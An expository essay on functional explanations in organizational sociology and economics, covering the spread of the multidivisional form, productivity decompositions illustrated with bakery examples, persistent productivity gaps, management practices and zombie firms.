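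Arthur Stinchcombe had described the same chain of causes in 1968 as a loop, like central heating. When cold weather lowers the temperature of a room, the thermostat switches on the furnace, which brings the temperature back up. The furnace runs because of its effect on the temperature. Similarly, a bakery near a railway station might open at five in the morning, which keeps sales up. When a rival takes some of its customers, the owner sees sales fall and keeps the early hours. Selection can complete the loop instead, if bakeries that open late go out of business. Stinchcombe thought that many different processes could link the effect back to the feature, and that researchers could test for them as they test any other causal claim.

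Stinchcombe also counted as functional the case of an owner who opens early because she *expects* to sell more. Elster called that an intentional explanation. The difference, based on Wright's comments, is that an expected effect can cause a decision even if it never happens, whereas a functional explanation depends on the actual effect. The distinction matters for companies because their managers nearly always have some benefit in mind.

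### Can an explanation come before its mechanism?

The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended functional explanation in Marx's theory of history, thought that Elster asked for too much. He argued that it can be reasonable to believe that giraffes have long necks because long necks help them feed, without knowing how the neck's usefulness brought it about. Such a claim about why a feature exists is supported by a *consequence law*, a regularity of the form "whenever a feature would have a certain effect, the feature appears". Cohen would test a proposed law by looking for parallel cases that fit it and parallel cases that do not.

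But a third factor can produce the same regularity. Suppose ambitious owners tend to choose sites near stations and also like to get up early. Early opening would then appear wherever it was useful, and Cohen's law would hold, but the usefulness of early opening would not explain why owners did it. We would not find the mistake by collecting more such cases. Cohen is right that we can have good grounds for a functional explanation before we know the mechanism, but those grounds are weak until we have ruled out explanations like this one.

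A functional explanation claims that a practice has some effect and that the practice exists because of that effect. The philosopher Harold Kincaid argues in *Assessing Functional Explanations in the Social Sciences* (1990) that evidence can bear on both claims. He concedes that much functionalism is bad science, but attributes this to how it has been carried out, not to the principle. On this view, the mechanism is one useful kind of evidence among several.

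*Mechanisms and Functional Hypotheses in Social Science* (2022) accepts part of this but points out a difficulty with the second claim, that early opening persists because it raises sales. The cause in that claim is itself a causal relation, so a researcher has to compare places where early opening raises sales with places where it does not, as well as comparing bakeries that open early with bakeries that open late.

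Suppose a hundred bakeries near stations and a hundred in suburbs without commuters all open at five. If 80 of the station bakeries and 78 of the suburban ones still do so ten years later, extra sales to commuters do not explain why the practice persists. If the figures are 80 and 30, they probably do. But the second result could arise either because station bakeries that opened later went out of business or because suburban owners noticed their shops were empty at five and began opening later. To identify the mechanism, the researcher needs a record of which bakeries went out of business and which changed their hours.

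The mechanism does not have to describe what anyone was thinking. Kincaid (2021), in *Mechanisms, good and bad*, distinguishes the steps between a cause and its effect from the lower-level parts that make up either of them. Elster wanted an account of individuals, which is a demand for the parts. For the bakeries, the steps are enough. *Mechanisms and Functional Hypotheses in Social Science* likewise concludes that a mechanism need not take the form of individual people's actions.

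In 1996 Philip Pettit, another philosopher, defended a weaker version of the claim. He proposed that a feature may be there out of habit, or for any other reason, while selection has no current effect on it. But if the feature came under threat, organizations that lost it would do badly, and it would return. Pettit called this *virtual selection*. It explains why a feature is hard to get rid of, but not how it arose or even why it is there now. Suppose the sun keeps a house at 20 degrees all summer, and the thermostat is set to 15. The heating never comes on, so it does not explain the temperature, but it does explain why the temperature will not fall to 10.

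This seems a sensible account of many dull but necessary features, such as keeping accounts. Recent bankruptcies among rivals without accounts don't explain why most firms keep them today. But anyone can imagine a selective force that would act if a feature were lost. The claim is testable only if some organizations do lose the feature, perhaps through a merger or a change in the law, and researchers track what happens to them.

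### The multidivisional company

The best-known test case is the *multidivisional form*, or M-form, a way of organizing large companies. At the start of the twentieth century, a big American manufacturer typically had one production department, one sales department and so on, each serving the whole company. Du Pont, which had made explosives, found this unworkable after it moved into paints and dyes. In the 1920s Du Pont and General Motors adopted the M-form, in which each product, brand or region has its own division. Each division runs its daily business and is responsible for its own profit. A general office monitors the divisions' results, decides which of them get money and plans for the company as a whole. Most of the largest American companies eventually adopted the M-form too.

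The historian Alfred Chandler argued in 1962 that companies needed the multidivisional form (M-form) once they made many different products, because it freed top executives from daily operations to plan. The economist Oliver Williamson added that the general office could keep division managers from pursuing their own goals, so a large company with divisions would behave more like the textbook profit-maximizing firm. On both accounts, the M-form is common because it is more efficient.

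Armour and Teece (1978), in *Organizational Structure and Economic Performance*, tested Williamson's version on oil companies between 1955 and 1973. Companies with the M-form were more profitable while it was spreading through the industry, but the difference disappeared once the spread was over. They took this as support for Williamson but wanted more studies before generalizing.

The disappearance of the difference in earnings fits the efficiency account. If every company that would gain from divisions now has them, the remaining companies do not need them, and there is no reason to expect either group to earn more. Stinchcombe's loop can also hide the connection between a cause and its effect. In a well-heated house, the furnace burns the most fuel on the coldest days while the room stays at 20 degrees, so comparing fuel use with room temperature would show almost no connection between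 them.

The same figures could arise even if the M-form did nothing for profits. If well-run companies try new ideas first, the companies using the M-form will have higher profits while it is spreading, and the gap will close when ordinary companies adopt it too. Oil may also be an unusual industry to test, because an oil company's wells, refineries and filling stations depend on one another and are hard to run as separate businesses. Another study of oil companies that adopted divisions, published in 1985, found no clear effect on their performance.

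The sociologist Neil Fligstein (2000), in *The spread of the multidivisional form among large firms, 1919–1979*, a reprint of his 1985 article, found three circumstances in which large American firms adopted the multidivisional form. They did so when they had a strategy of selling several products, related or unrelated, when their president had come up through sales or finance, or when other firms in their industry had adopted it. The first is what Chandler would expect.

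The last two findings are hard to explain by efficiency alone. If only the benefit mattered, two equally diversified companies should have been about equally likely to adopt divisions, whoever ran them. Presidents from finance may have been quicker to see the advantage, or they may have preferred a structure that let them run a company through its accounts, the method they knew. Similarly, a company might follow its rivals because they were making more money, or because divisions had become normal for a large company. Palmer and colleagues (1993), in *Late Adoption of the Multidivisional Form by Large United-States Corporations*, found that institutional pressures did much to spread the form in the 1960s, which suggests that conformity was at least an important motive by then.

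The speed at which a feature spreads does not show whether selection caused the spread, because profit-seeking, fashion and selection can all produce the same curve. *The Diffusion of an Administrative Innovation* found that a simple model of how new technologies spread also fitted the M-form well in two groups of large industrial firms. Models of this kind usually give an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. But selection can produce such a curve without any imitation. If bakeries with a feature start with 1 per cent of sales and grow 20 per cent a year while their rivals do not grow, they have 6 per cent of sales after ten years, about half after twenty-five and 99 per cent after fifty.

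These studies establish only part of the loop. They show that large firms differed in structure and tended to adopt divisions when they had the kind of business that divisions suit. In one industry, for a time, the firms with divisions also earned more. The studies do not show that divisions caused the extra profit, or that profit then kept the form going, whether because firms without it shrank or because others copied the most profitable adopters. Even if firms did copy successful ones, that would not prove that the form worked. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa cite a 2001 computer model by David Strang and Michael Macy in which firms that imitate successful firms are especially prone to adopting worthless fads.

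Elster's third and fourth conditions fail because executives installed divisions to get the benefits that Chandler described. On Elster's terms, the spread of the M-form calls mainly for an intentional explanation. Fligstein's evidence also concerns existing firms that changed themselves. This is adaptation if the population consists of firms, though if it consists of structures, each imitation would count as a copy. Selection may still have helped the form spread, but data on who adopted it can't show whether it did.

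### What a researcher has to show

Before saying that a trait exists because it helps organizations survive, a researcher needs evidence for four things:

1. Organizations in the population differed in the trait. If all of them have always had it, selection had nothing to work on.
2. The trait itself improved their chances of surviving, growing or attracting copies. The comparison has to be between organizations that were otherwise alike, including in how well their managers ran them beforehand.
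3. Those better chances account for how common the trait is. This means counting how many organizations closed, grew, copied others or changed their minds for unrelated reasons.
4. The trait lasts longer where it helps than where it does not.

Even all four together do not explain where the trait first came from, as Weber saw. Anyone who also claims that selection worked regardless of people's aims has to show that the trait also did well in organizations that adopted it for some other reason, such as a bakery whose owner dislikes beggars and so gives no bread away.

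A functional explanation is much easier to refute than to establish. As Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa point out, evidence that a feature does not work is a strong reason to reject the claim that it exists because it works. The one complication is that the feature may have helped in the past. A company can keep running a department it set up for customers who have since disappeared. In that case, survival explains why such departments spread but not why this one is still open.

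## How much of an industry's change comes from replacing firms?

For most traits, the records are too poor to show how much of a trait's spread came from selection. The main exception is *productivity*, the amount a business produces from its labour and other inputs, because census offices regularly ask factories for their output, staff and costs. In 1992 Baily, Hulten and Campbell used such records to split productivity growth in American manufacturing into change within surviving factories, shifts of market share between them, and the entry and exit of factories.

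According to figures collected in *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, 2001), more than one in ten American jobs disappears each year, and more than one in ten is new. Most of this movement is between businesses that sell much the same things, and only about a tenth is from one narrowly defined industry to another.

### Splitting the change

Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan refined the method of 1992. They define an industry's productivity as the average for its members, giving larger members more weight, and write its change as

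$$\Delta P = \sum_{C} s_0\,\Delta p + \sum_{C} (p_0 - P_0)\,\Delta s + \sum_{C} \Delta p\,\Delta s + \sum_{N} s_1 (p_1 - P_0) - \sum_{X} s_0 (p_0 - P_0)$$

- $P$ is the industry's productivity, and $p$ is that of a single business.
- $s$ is the business's share of the industry, in output or in labour.
- The subscript 0 means the start of the period and 1 the end, and $\Delta$ is the change between them.
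- $C$ stands for the businesses that continue throughout, $N$ for new ones and $X$ for those that exit.

Economists call the five sums the within, between, cross, entry and exit terms. If no business enters, the between and exit terms add up to the selection term of the Price equation, and the within and cross terms add up to its other term. The Price equation has no counterpart to the entry term.

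Take a town that has three bakeries at any one time. The Corner closes during the period and the Harbour opens.

| Bakery | Share of hours worked, start | Loaves per hour, start | Share of hours worked, end | Loaves per hour, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | 40% | 20 | 30% | 24 |
| Station | 40% | 30 | 50% | 36 |
| Corner | 20% | 15 | closed | closed |
| Harbour | not yet open | not yet open | 20% | 26 |

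The town's average rises from 23 loaves an hour to 30.4, a gain of 7.4. The within term is 0.4 × 4 + 0.4 × 6, or 4.0. The between term is 0.3 + 0.7, or 1.0, because the Mill started 3 loaves below average and lost a tenth of the town's hours, while the Station started 7 above and gained a tenth. The cross term is 0.1 × 6 − 0.1 × 4, or 0.2, because the Station improved more and also gained share. The Harbour's opening adds 0.2 × (26 − 23), or 0.6, and the Corner's closing adds 0.2 × (23 − 15), or 1.6. Replacement therefore accounts for 2.2 of the 7.4 loaves, or about 30 per cent.

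### Better than whom?

The formula counts the Harbour's opening as a gain because 26 loaves an hour is more than the town's old average of 23. But by then the other two bakeries together average 31.5, so the town's average would be higher without the Harbour. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, therefore compare new firms with the survivors at the end of the period, and closed firms with the survivors at the start. They split the survivors' gain into the rise in their average productivity, ignoring size, and the rise in the tendency for more productive firms to be larger.

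| Source of the gain | New and closed bakeries compared with the town's starting average | New and closed bakeries compared with the survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Change within survivors | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Shifts of share between survivors | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Cross term | 0.2 | none |
| Entry | 0.6 | −1.1 |
| Exit | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Total | 7.4 | 7.4 |

The Harbour bakes 11 more loaves an hour than the Corner did, which adds 2.2 loaves to the town's average because the Harbour has a fifth of the town's hours. Melitz and Polanec in effect first subtract the 6.5 loaves that the survivors gained in the same period. That leaves 4.5, which adds 0.9 to the average, so replacement accounts for only 12 per cent of the change. Their figure is better if the Corner would have improved as much as its rivals had it stayed open, perhaps because the gains came from an oven that any baker could buy. The 2.2 figure is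 better if the Corner closed because it never improved.

The choice of formula makes a large difference in real data. In Slovenian manufacturing, output per worker rose by 50 log points, or about 65 per cent, between 1995 and 2000, after the country had freed prices and privatized state firms. New firms contributed 9.9 of the 50 points by the formula of Foster and colleagues, but −2.3 by that of Melitz and Polanec, because in every year they were less productive than existing firms. The two methods nearly agree about change within surviving firms, which comes to about 32 points by the first and 33 by the second. They differ in how they divide the remainder between replacement and survivors taking share from one another. When productivity is measured against labour and capital together, the methods also disagree about change within firms, which comes to 19 of 38 points by the first and 27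 by the second.

### Factories and shops

Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan applied their formula to American factories between 1977 and 1987. In the average industry, *multifactor productivity* (output relative to labour, equipment, buildings and materials together) rose by about 10 per cent. Change within surviving factories accounted for 48 per cent of the rise, and replacement for 26 per cent. The between term accounted for −8 per cent and the cross term for 34 per cent.

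That cross term is hard to interpret. It may grow because factories that improve win customers, but it will also grow if a factory's records overstate its output in 1987, because its productivity and market share will then both seem to have risen. To reduce the effect of such errors, Foster and colleagues also tried a method adapted from Griliches and Regev, which averages each factory's share and productivity over the two years. By this method, change within surviving factories made up 65 per cent, shifts of share 10 per cent and replacement 25 per cent.

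Both methods attribute about a quarter of the growth to replacement, but they compare new factories with a fixed average for the whole industry. In 1987 the new factories were slightly less productive than the surviving ones, so Melitz and Polanec's method, which compares the two groups, would put the contribution of entry a little below zero. The only gain from replacement would then come from closing weak factories. These figures fit Witt's view that economies change mainly through learning fairly well, although selection also had a substantial effect.

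The contribution of replacement also depends on the length of the period studied. Factories that close within a given year have about 2 per cent of manufacturing jobs, while those that close within ten years have 28 per cent. New factories also tend to start out less productive and catch up later, as the weakest close and the others gain experience. Economists who compare one year with the next therefore tend to find that replacement contributes little, while those who compare years a decade apart find a much larger contribution. Replacement also contributes more in recessions. Between 1977 and 1982, a period that ended in a severe slump, the within term for multifactor productivity was negative, so what growth there was came from elsewhere.

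Much of an industry's change can happen without replacement, even during an upheaval like the one in American steel. In the 1970s and 1980s, mini-mills, which are small plants that melt scrap, took over a large part of the industry, but many old mills also refitted and cut their staff. The average steelworker's mill had 7,000 employees in 1980 and 4,000 in 1985. Output per hour rose by about 30 per cent between 1977 and 1987, and the within term, which measures improvement inside continuing mills, made up 93 per cent of that rise.

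Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006), in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*, found that nearly all the growth in American retail labour productivity in the 1990s came from new shops displacing much less productive ones. This seems to be the strongest evidence for the organizational ecologists' expectation that industries change by replacement.

However, the retail study counts shops, not firms, and many of the new shops belonged to national chains. Between 1977 and 2007, firms with a single shop went from half of American retail sales and jobs to a third, almost entirely because large chains grew. The chains' shops were about 35 per cent more productive. When an existing chain opens its hundredth branch and an independent grocer closes, one shop has replaced another, but no new firm has entered. Independent owners did not learn to run their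 shops like the chains, so the change was still selection, but it worked largely through the growth of firms that copied their own branches. The same caution applies to factories. A company that shuts an old plant and opens a better one has adapted, but the plant figures record an exit and an entry.

### Do the more productive firms grow faster?

Selection among surviving firms should move market share towards the more productive ones. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, looked for this in about 36,000 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, Britain and the United States between 2000 and 2007. They measured how much of the year-to-year growth in output per worker came from shifts in market share. In the median industry, these shifts accounted for 10 per cent of growth in France, 9 per cent in the United States, 6 per cent in Britain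 and −1 per cent in Germany. Change within firms accounted for nearly all the rest, and in Germany for slightly more than the total.

In these figures, selection was no stronger in Britain and the United States, even though governments there regulate business less. It was also not reliably stronger in some industries than in others. In textiles, for example, shifts of share made up 57 per cent of growth in France, but their contribution was negative in the other three countries.

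Productivity varies widely among firms in the same industry. In Britain, a firm one standard deviation above its industry's average produces more than three times as much per worker as a firm one standard deviation below. Since productivity varies this much, weak selection on it must come from a weak link between productivity and growth. Dosi and colleagues tested this link directly and found that, in the median industry, productivity accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in firms' sales growth in France, 18 per cent in Germany, 15 per cent in the United States and 14 per cent in Britain.

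Even these figures probably overstate selection. Almost all of the effect came from recent changes in productivity, with firms selling more when their productivity had just risen. A standing lead over rivals, which is what matters for the spread of a lasting trait, explained close to nothing. A recent change may also be partly a result of growth, because a factory with more orders and the same staff produces more per worker. Dosi and colleagues found no sign that past growth generally raised later productivity, but they accept that any such effect would make their estimates too high.

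In *Corporate performances and market selection* (2010), Bottazzi, Secchi and others had already found that productivity explained only about 3 to 5 per cent of the variation in growth among Italian and French firms. Their method set aside lasting differences between firms, which may be one reason their figure was lower.

Inefficient firms may still be at risk of closing, since neither result rules that out. Dosi and colleagues could not distinguish firms that closed from firms that dropped out of the database. They also left out firms with fewer than 20 employees, and their American sample included only firms listed on the stock exchange. Foster and colleagues cite several studies in which less productive factories were more likely to close, even after allowing for size and age. Selection on productivity may work more by closing the worst producers than by expanding the best, which would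 leave wide productivity gaps between the survivors.

### Productivity is not profit

A firm stays open if it can pay its bills, which depends on what customers will pay as well as on how much it produces. Most of the studies above could not separate the two because censuses rarely record what each firm charges. They instead measured output as sales, adjusted for the average price in the industry.

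Suppose three bakeries each spend £50 on an hour's work, leaving aside the cost of flour. The first bakes 30 loaves and sells them at £2 each, taking £60. The second bakes 40 and passes on some of the saving by charging £1.70, taking £68. The third bakes 30 but can charge £2.30 because it is next to a busy station, so it takes £69. Measured by sales, the second bakery is about 13 per cent more productive than the first, although it bakes a third more loaves. The third looks the most productive and makes the largest profit, although it bakes no more than the first.

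Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, studied industries with separate data on each producer's prices and quantities. Producers that made more from the same inputs tended to charge less, while those with high revenue from the same inputs tended to charge more. Efficiency and demand each helped producers survive, but they push prices in opposite directions, so earlier studies that did not separate them understated the effect of both.

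This supports the idea that markets select on profitability, and efficiency is only one source of profit. A good location, a loyal clientele or a lack of nearby rivals can also keep a firm open. So even if productivity hardly predicts growth, selection could still be strong on traits that raise demand.

Prices also affect the estimates of replacement. Young firms charge less than established ones, so sales figures make them look less productive than they are. Melitz and Polanec recognize, for example, that new firms in Slovenia may have been closer to the survivors in physical productivity than their own figures suggest.

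### A weaker response since 2000

How strongly firms respond to their own productivity can change over time. Economists track this partly through the rate of *job reallocation*, which is the jobs that businesses create by opening or expanding plus the jobs they destroy by shrinking or closing, as a share of all jobs. This rate has fallen for decades in the United States.

Job reallocation could fall for two reasons. Firms' fortunes might have become more alike, so fewer firms have reason to hire or lay off workers. Or firms might respond less to the same fortunes, so that a bakery that becomes more productive than its rivals now hires one extra worker where it would once have hired two. In *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020) found that shocks to firms' productivity had become more varied, while employment responded less to productivity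 than before. The weaker response explained a significant part of the fall in job reallocation, and they found suggestive evidence that it had held back productivity in the economy as a whole.

In a 2018 draft of *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, Decker and colleagues found that the response of young high-tech firms after 2000 was about two-thirds of its 1990s peak, and only about half in high-tech manufacturing. They estimated that by 2010 the weaker response was reducing productivity in high-tech manufacturing by as much as 2 per cent a year. They inferred that it had become harder or more expensive for firms to adjust their workforces, though they did not observe those costs directly. Young firms hire and fire more than old ones, and Americans were starting fewer firms, but the ageing of firms explained only about a quarter of the fall in reallocation.

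Reallocation can fall without selection getting weaker. Much of the decline before 2000 came from retail, where national chains were replacing independent shops. The chains' shops open and close at about a fifteenth of the rate of single-shop firms, so turnover fell as these more productive shops took over.

The estimated size of the loss also depends on how economists measure productivity. In *Macro and Micro Dynamics of Productivity*, Blackwood, Foster and colleagues (2021) compared two common measures for American factories. The measures varied by similar amounts and had similar links with growth and survival, but the choice between them strongly affected estimates of how well the industry allocates its labour and capital, and of how much that allocation has worsened.

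In *Should-Read*, the economic policy centre Equitable Growth objected that the draft's years after 2000 include the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, while the earlier years contain nothing like it. The crisis cannot explain the whole decline, because job reallocation in the information industries had already fallen sharply by the mid-2000s. But the draft's estimate of how firms respond to productivity covers the whole period after 2000, so the crisis may account for some of the weakening in that response.

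## Why do badly run organizations survive?

Competition left firms with very unequal productivity in the same industry even when American firms responded more strongly to their own productivity than they do now. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson 2010) compares factories within narrow American manufacturing industries, such as saw-blade making. In the average industry, a factory at the 90th percentile of productivity gets 1.92 times as much output from the same labour, equipment and materials as one at the 10th percentile. In China and India the average ratio is more than five to one. These figures measure output by sales, and the gaps in physical output are wider because efficient producers tend to charge less.

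Productivity gaps between factories also last. On average, a factory keeps 60 to 80 per cent of its lead or shortfall from one year to the next. At 70 per cent, about a third of the gap would remain after three years and a sixth after five. This average probably mixes two kinds of gap. Part of any year's figure is luck or bad record-keeping, which soon passes, and the rest may last much longer. Baily, Hulten and Campbell (1992) found that many factories kept their place in their industry's ranking. They also found unproductive factories opening and productive ones closing.

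More productive factories survive more often, and Syverson reports that this holds in almost every country, period and industry that economists have studied. But less productive factories last long enough, and new ones open often enough, to keep the differences in productivity large.

Hsieh and Klenow (2008), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, estimated how much such gaps lower productivity. If workers and machines moved freely, a factory where one more worker brought in more money than elsewhere would keep hiring until the difference disappeared. Lasting differences therefore suggest that something, such as cheap loans to favoured firms, keeps workers and machines where they are. They calculated that if these differences were only as large in China and India as in the United States, manufacturing productivity would be 30 to 50 per cent higher in China and 40 to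 60 per cent higher in India. Klenow (2022) reckons that this misallocation may explain about half of China's gap with the United States in manufacturing productivity, and a third of India's.

Rotemberg and White (2017) repeat Hsieh and Klenow's own warning that errors in the data can look like misallocation. A factory that reports twice its true sales will appear to need more workers. If Chinese and Indian records contain more such mistakes than American ones, the estimates are too high.

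### Management practices

One reason for the gaps may be that some firms are better managed. Syverson describes a 2007 study in which Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen had interviewers telephone plant managers at more than 700 medium-sized firms in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. The interviewers scored each firm on 18 practices, such as how it tracked production and how it decided on promotions. They asked open questions and did not tell the managers they were being scored. Over 60 firms had a second interview with a different interviewer, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.73, so the scoring was fairly reliable.

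Firms that scored higher on these 18 practices were more productive, grew faster and were more likely to survive. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of scores was associated with 3.2 to 7.5 per cent higher productivity. The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of productivity itself is 32 per cent, so the difference associated with the scores is between a tenth and a quarter as large.

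Management scores were higher where competition was stronger. They were lower in family firms that had passed to the founder's eldest son, although family ownership itself was associated with slightly better management. Britain and France, which have traditionally favoured eldest sons and given family firms relief from inheritance tax, had more very badly managed firms than the other two countries.

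A successful firm may find it easier to manage itself well, so Bloom and Van Reenen looked only at the differences in management that went with competition and eldest-son succession. They found an even larger effect of management on productivity. That is convincing only if competition and inheritance affect productivity through management alone, which is doubtful because competition might also push a firm to buy better machines.

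*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2011) gives better evidence, from an experiment with large textile firms in India. There were 17 firms, according to *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomized trials. Consultants diagnosed problems at all the plants in the study, then helped a randomly chosen group carry out the recommendations, which included recording defects, holding daily quality meetings and giving people defined responsibilities. The other plants mostly did not adopt the more complicated practices on their own.

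In the 2013 published version of their study, Bloom and colleagues reported that the consultants' help raised productivity by 17 per cent in the first year, compared with 11 per cent in their 2011 estimate. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials of this kind, defects fell by about a third, inventory fell by a sixth, and yearly profits rose by about $325,000. The consultants would normally have charged around $250,000, so a firm that hired them could have recovered the fee in nine or ten months.

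The sample is small, and these were large firms in one trade, so the gain may not carry over to other businesses. But the practices were neither secret nor new. J-PAL reports, on evidence it calls speculative, that the owners had apparently doubted that simple measures, such as recording defects and machine stoppages, would pay, and that they had often never heard of the less common practices.

These firms survived competition because better-run rivals could not easily take their business. Bloom and colleagues think that a shortage of managers' time restricted how far a good firm could expand, since an owner who has to watch over every plant in person can run only a limited number. The firms that received help opened more plants within three years, so good management did lead to growth, but outsiders had to supply it first.

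### What shelters a poor performer

Syverson has a simple model of how unequal firms can coexist indefinitely. In this model, every firm reaches a size beyond which growth is unprofitable, because its costs rise or because it has to cut prices to find more customers. Suppose a town buys 1,500 loaves a day at £2 each. The better of its two bakeries makes 1,000 loaves at £1 each, but any more would need a night shift and cost £2.20 each. The other bakery spends £1.80 a loaf. It can sell the remaining 500 loaves and make £100 a day, because the better bakery would lose money by making them itself.

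Distance has a similar effect. If the next bakery is far enough away that villagers would pay 30p more to avoid the trip, the village bakery can spend up to 30p more on each loaf than its rival and stay open. A licence that keeps out newcomers, or a tariff on imports, can protect a whole industry in the same way.

*Sunk costs*, which a business cannot recover by closing, protect firms that are already open. Suppose fitting out a bakery costs £50,000 and the fittings have no resale value. An existing bakery that clears £2,000 a year after wages and running costs will stay open, since closing would bring in nothing. A newcomer who could clear twice as much from the same customers would earn only 8 per cent on the £50,000, and will stay away if investors want 10. In Syverson's model, newcomers also have to pay before they know how productive they will be. Some turn out to be unproductive, and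 those that can still cover their running costs stay in business.

### What the owner will accept

These examples assume that owners stay in business whenever they can make money. Gimeno, Folta and colleagues (1997), in *Survival of the fittest?*, proposed that some firms survive while others that perform equally well do not because each firm has its own *threshold* of performance, below which the owner gives up. For a small new business, the threshold depends on what the owner could earn elsewhere, how much it would cost to change occupation, and how much the owner enjoys running a business.

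Suppose two bakeries each bring their owners £18,000 a year. One owner could earn £30,000 as an accountant, would lose the equivalent of £2,000 a year by switching, and values being her own boss at £4,000 a year. Her threshold for staying open is therefore £24,000, so she closes. The other could earn £20,000 in a supermarket, would lose £3,000 a year by switching, and also values independence at £4,000. His threshold is £13,000, so he stays open, and would do so even if the bakery brought him only £14,000.

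Gimeno and colleagues found strong support for the model among 1,547 founders of new American businesses. They could not observe the thresholds, so they inferred them from the founders' characteristics. Something else may therefore explain part of the result. For example, founders who have fewer alternatives because they are older may also have more savings to live on during a bad year.

If the model is right, owners' aims affect which firms close, even though nobody intends the overall result. A baker who gives bread away out of conviction may accept a lower income than a commercial rival, and so stay open longer on the same earnings. A trait can also improve a firm's performance without improving its chances of survival. An owner with a degree may run the bakery better but be just as likely to close it because of better offers elsewhere.

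The model suits businesses whose owners work in them. Shareholders in a large company get little pleasure from running it and can sell their shares quickly. Even owners who enjoy their work cannot pay suppliers once the cash runs out.

### Permanently failing organizations

The people who depend on an organization may keep it going after its owners would have given up. *Permanently Failing Organizations* (Meyer and Zucker, 1989) distinguishes an organization's performance from its persistence, and argues that many organizations perform poorly but last a long time. While a factory makes money, its owners want it to continue for the profits, its workers for the wages, and the town for the trade it brings. When the profits disappear, only the owners lose their reason to keep it open. The workers and the town may try harder to save it, because it is now more likely to close. *Organizational Extinction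 and Complex Systems*, a later discussion of the theory, gives the example of a union that blocks the closure of an unproductive plant to protect its members' jobs.

The outcome depends on who has more power. If the workers and the town can prevent closure but cannot make the factory profitable, it stays open but unprofitable. They may also resist changes that would improve it, since those often involve cutting jobs. Weber gave similar reasons why bureaucracies last.

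In some cases, this theory reverses the usual link between performance and survival, because failure mobilizes an organization's defenders. It is also easy to apply after the fact, because nearly every organization has somebody who depends on it. To test it, a researcher would have to measure the power of those people before the trouble starts and see whether that power predicts which organizations survive. The theory also doesn't specify who pays for the losses. In a private firm it is often a bank, but it may be the owners or the taxpayer.

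### Zombie firms

Economists use the term *zombie firm* for an insolvent business that keeps operating because lenders or governments support it. The best-known cases come from Japan. Share prices there lost about 60 per cent of their 1989 value within three years, and commercial land lost about half of its value in the ten years after 1992. Much of the property that secured bank loans was worth far less than before.

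Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap (2008), in *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan*, explain why Japanese banks kept lending to failing firms. A bank that called in a bad loan had to record the loss, which could push its capital below the international minimum. It usually had to set aside 70 per cent of the value of a loan it classed as at risk, but at most 15 per cent if it instead gave the borrower easier terms. Banks also hoped that borrowers would recover or that the state would rescue them, and the government pressed them to lend to smaller firms.

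Banks did not want to reveal these favours, so Caballero and colleagues looked for them in the interest that firms paid. For each listed firm, they calculated the least interest it could plausibly have owed, using the best rates available to any borrower, and counted it as a zombie if it paid less. By this measure, about 30 per cent of listed firms outside finance were zombies in the early 2000s, with about 15 per cent of the assets. Both shares had been much lower in the 1980s. The method could mislabel an exceptionally safe firm that borrowed at very low rates, but it has the advantage of ignoring profits, so the definition does not guarantee that zombies will have poor results.

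Zombies also harm healthy firms. They hold down prices by continuing to sell and hold up wages by keeping their staff, which leaves less profit for better firms that want to enter or expand. Caballero and colleagues found that healthy firms invested less and hired less in industries with more zombies. They estimated that investment in the 1990s was between 4 and 36 per cent a year lower, depending on the industry, than if the share of zombies had stayed at its historical average. A slump in an industry could produce both zombies and low investment, so these figures may overstate the damage. Caballero and colleagues also cite studies that found that, in many Japanese industries, the firms that closed were more productive than those that survived. Selection in those industries favoured less productive firms, although the banks were only trying to protect their own accounts.

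Most later researchers look at profits instead. They usually count a firm as a zombie if its earnings before interest and tax have not covered its interest payments for several years, typically three. Using a variant of this approach, Banerjee and Hofmann (2021) found that the share of zombies among listed firms in 14 advanced economies rose from about 4 per cent in the mid-1980s to as many as 15 per cent in 2017. The zombies held only 6 or 7 per cent of the assets.

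*Zombie firms in emerging Asia* (Hofmann, Liu and Shim 2026), the most recent large international count, covers ten economies, including China, India and South Korea. Between 2008 and 2021, zombies rose from about 11 to 17 per cent of firms and from 9 to 20 per cent of company debt. The zombies were older than other firms and lost money on average, yet paid slightly lower interest rates. Their banks tended to have more bad loans, as in Japan.

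About 95 per cent of these Asian zombie firms were still zombies a year later. At that rate, about 60 per cent would still be zombies after ten years. But Hofmann and colleagues stop counting a firm as a zombie only after it has covered its interest for three years in a row, so some of this persistence comes from their definition.

Other definitions give very different totals. Altman, Dai and Wang (2024), in *Global zombie companies*, also required a high predicted risk of default, and classed about 7 per cent of listed firms in the 20 largest economies as zombies in 2020. The Swiss business school IMD, in *How many firms around the world are in or close to corporate distress*, found that about a third of firms worldwide failed to cover their interest in 2022. That test is much looser because it counts firms after a single bad year, and many of them will have recovered.

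The share of zombie firms is not rising everywhere. Business Standard's *Corporate India sheds zombie firms as debt-servicing capacity improves* (2026) reports a study by the data company Dun & Bradstreet in which it fell from 8.1 per cent of listed Indian companies in 2017 to 5.5 per cent in 2025.

### Traits that cost little

If firms can survive for years without covering their interest, selection will have little effect on a trait that does only slight harm. In the first bakery example, the bakeries that gave bread away grew 20 percentage points a year more slowly than the others, and their share of the town's sales would fall from 50 to 10 per cent in about 12 years. If giving bread away slowed their growth by only one percentage point a year, the same fall would take about 220 years, and few towns keep the same bakeries, customers and prices for that long.

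People can keep a harmful practice for generations if they like it. Handing the firm to the eldest son seems to be an example, since firms that do this tend to be worse managed, but it gives families something they want. Other harmful practices persist because nobody has noticed the harm, such as the failure to record defects in the Indian textile plants. So the fact that a practice is common among old firms is poor evidence that it helps them.

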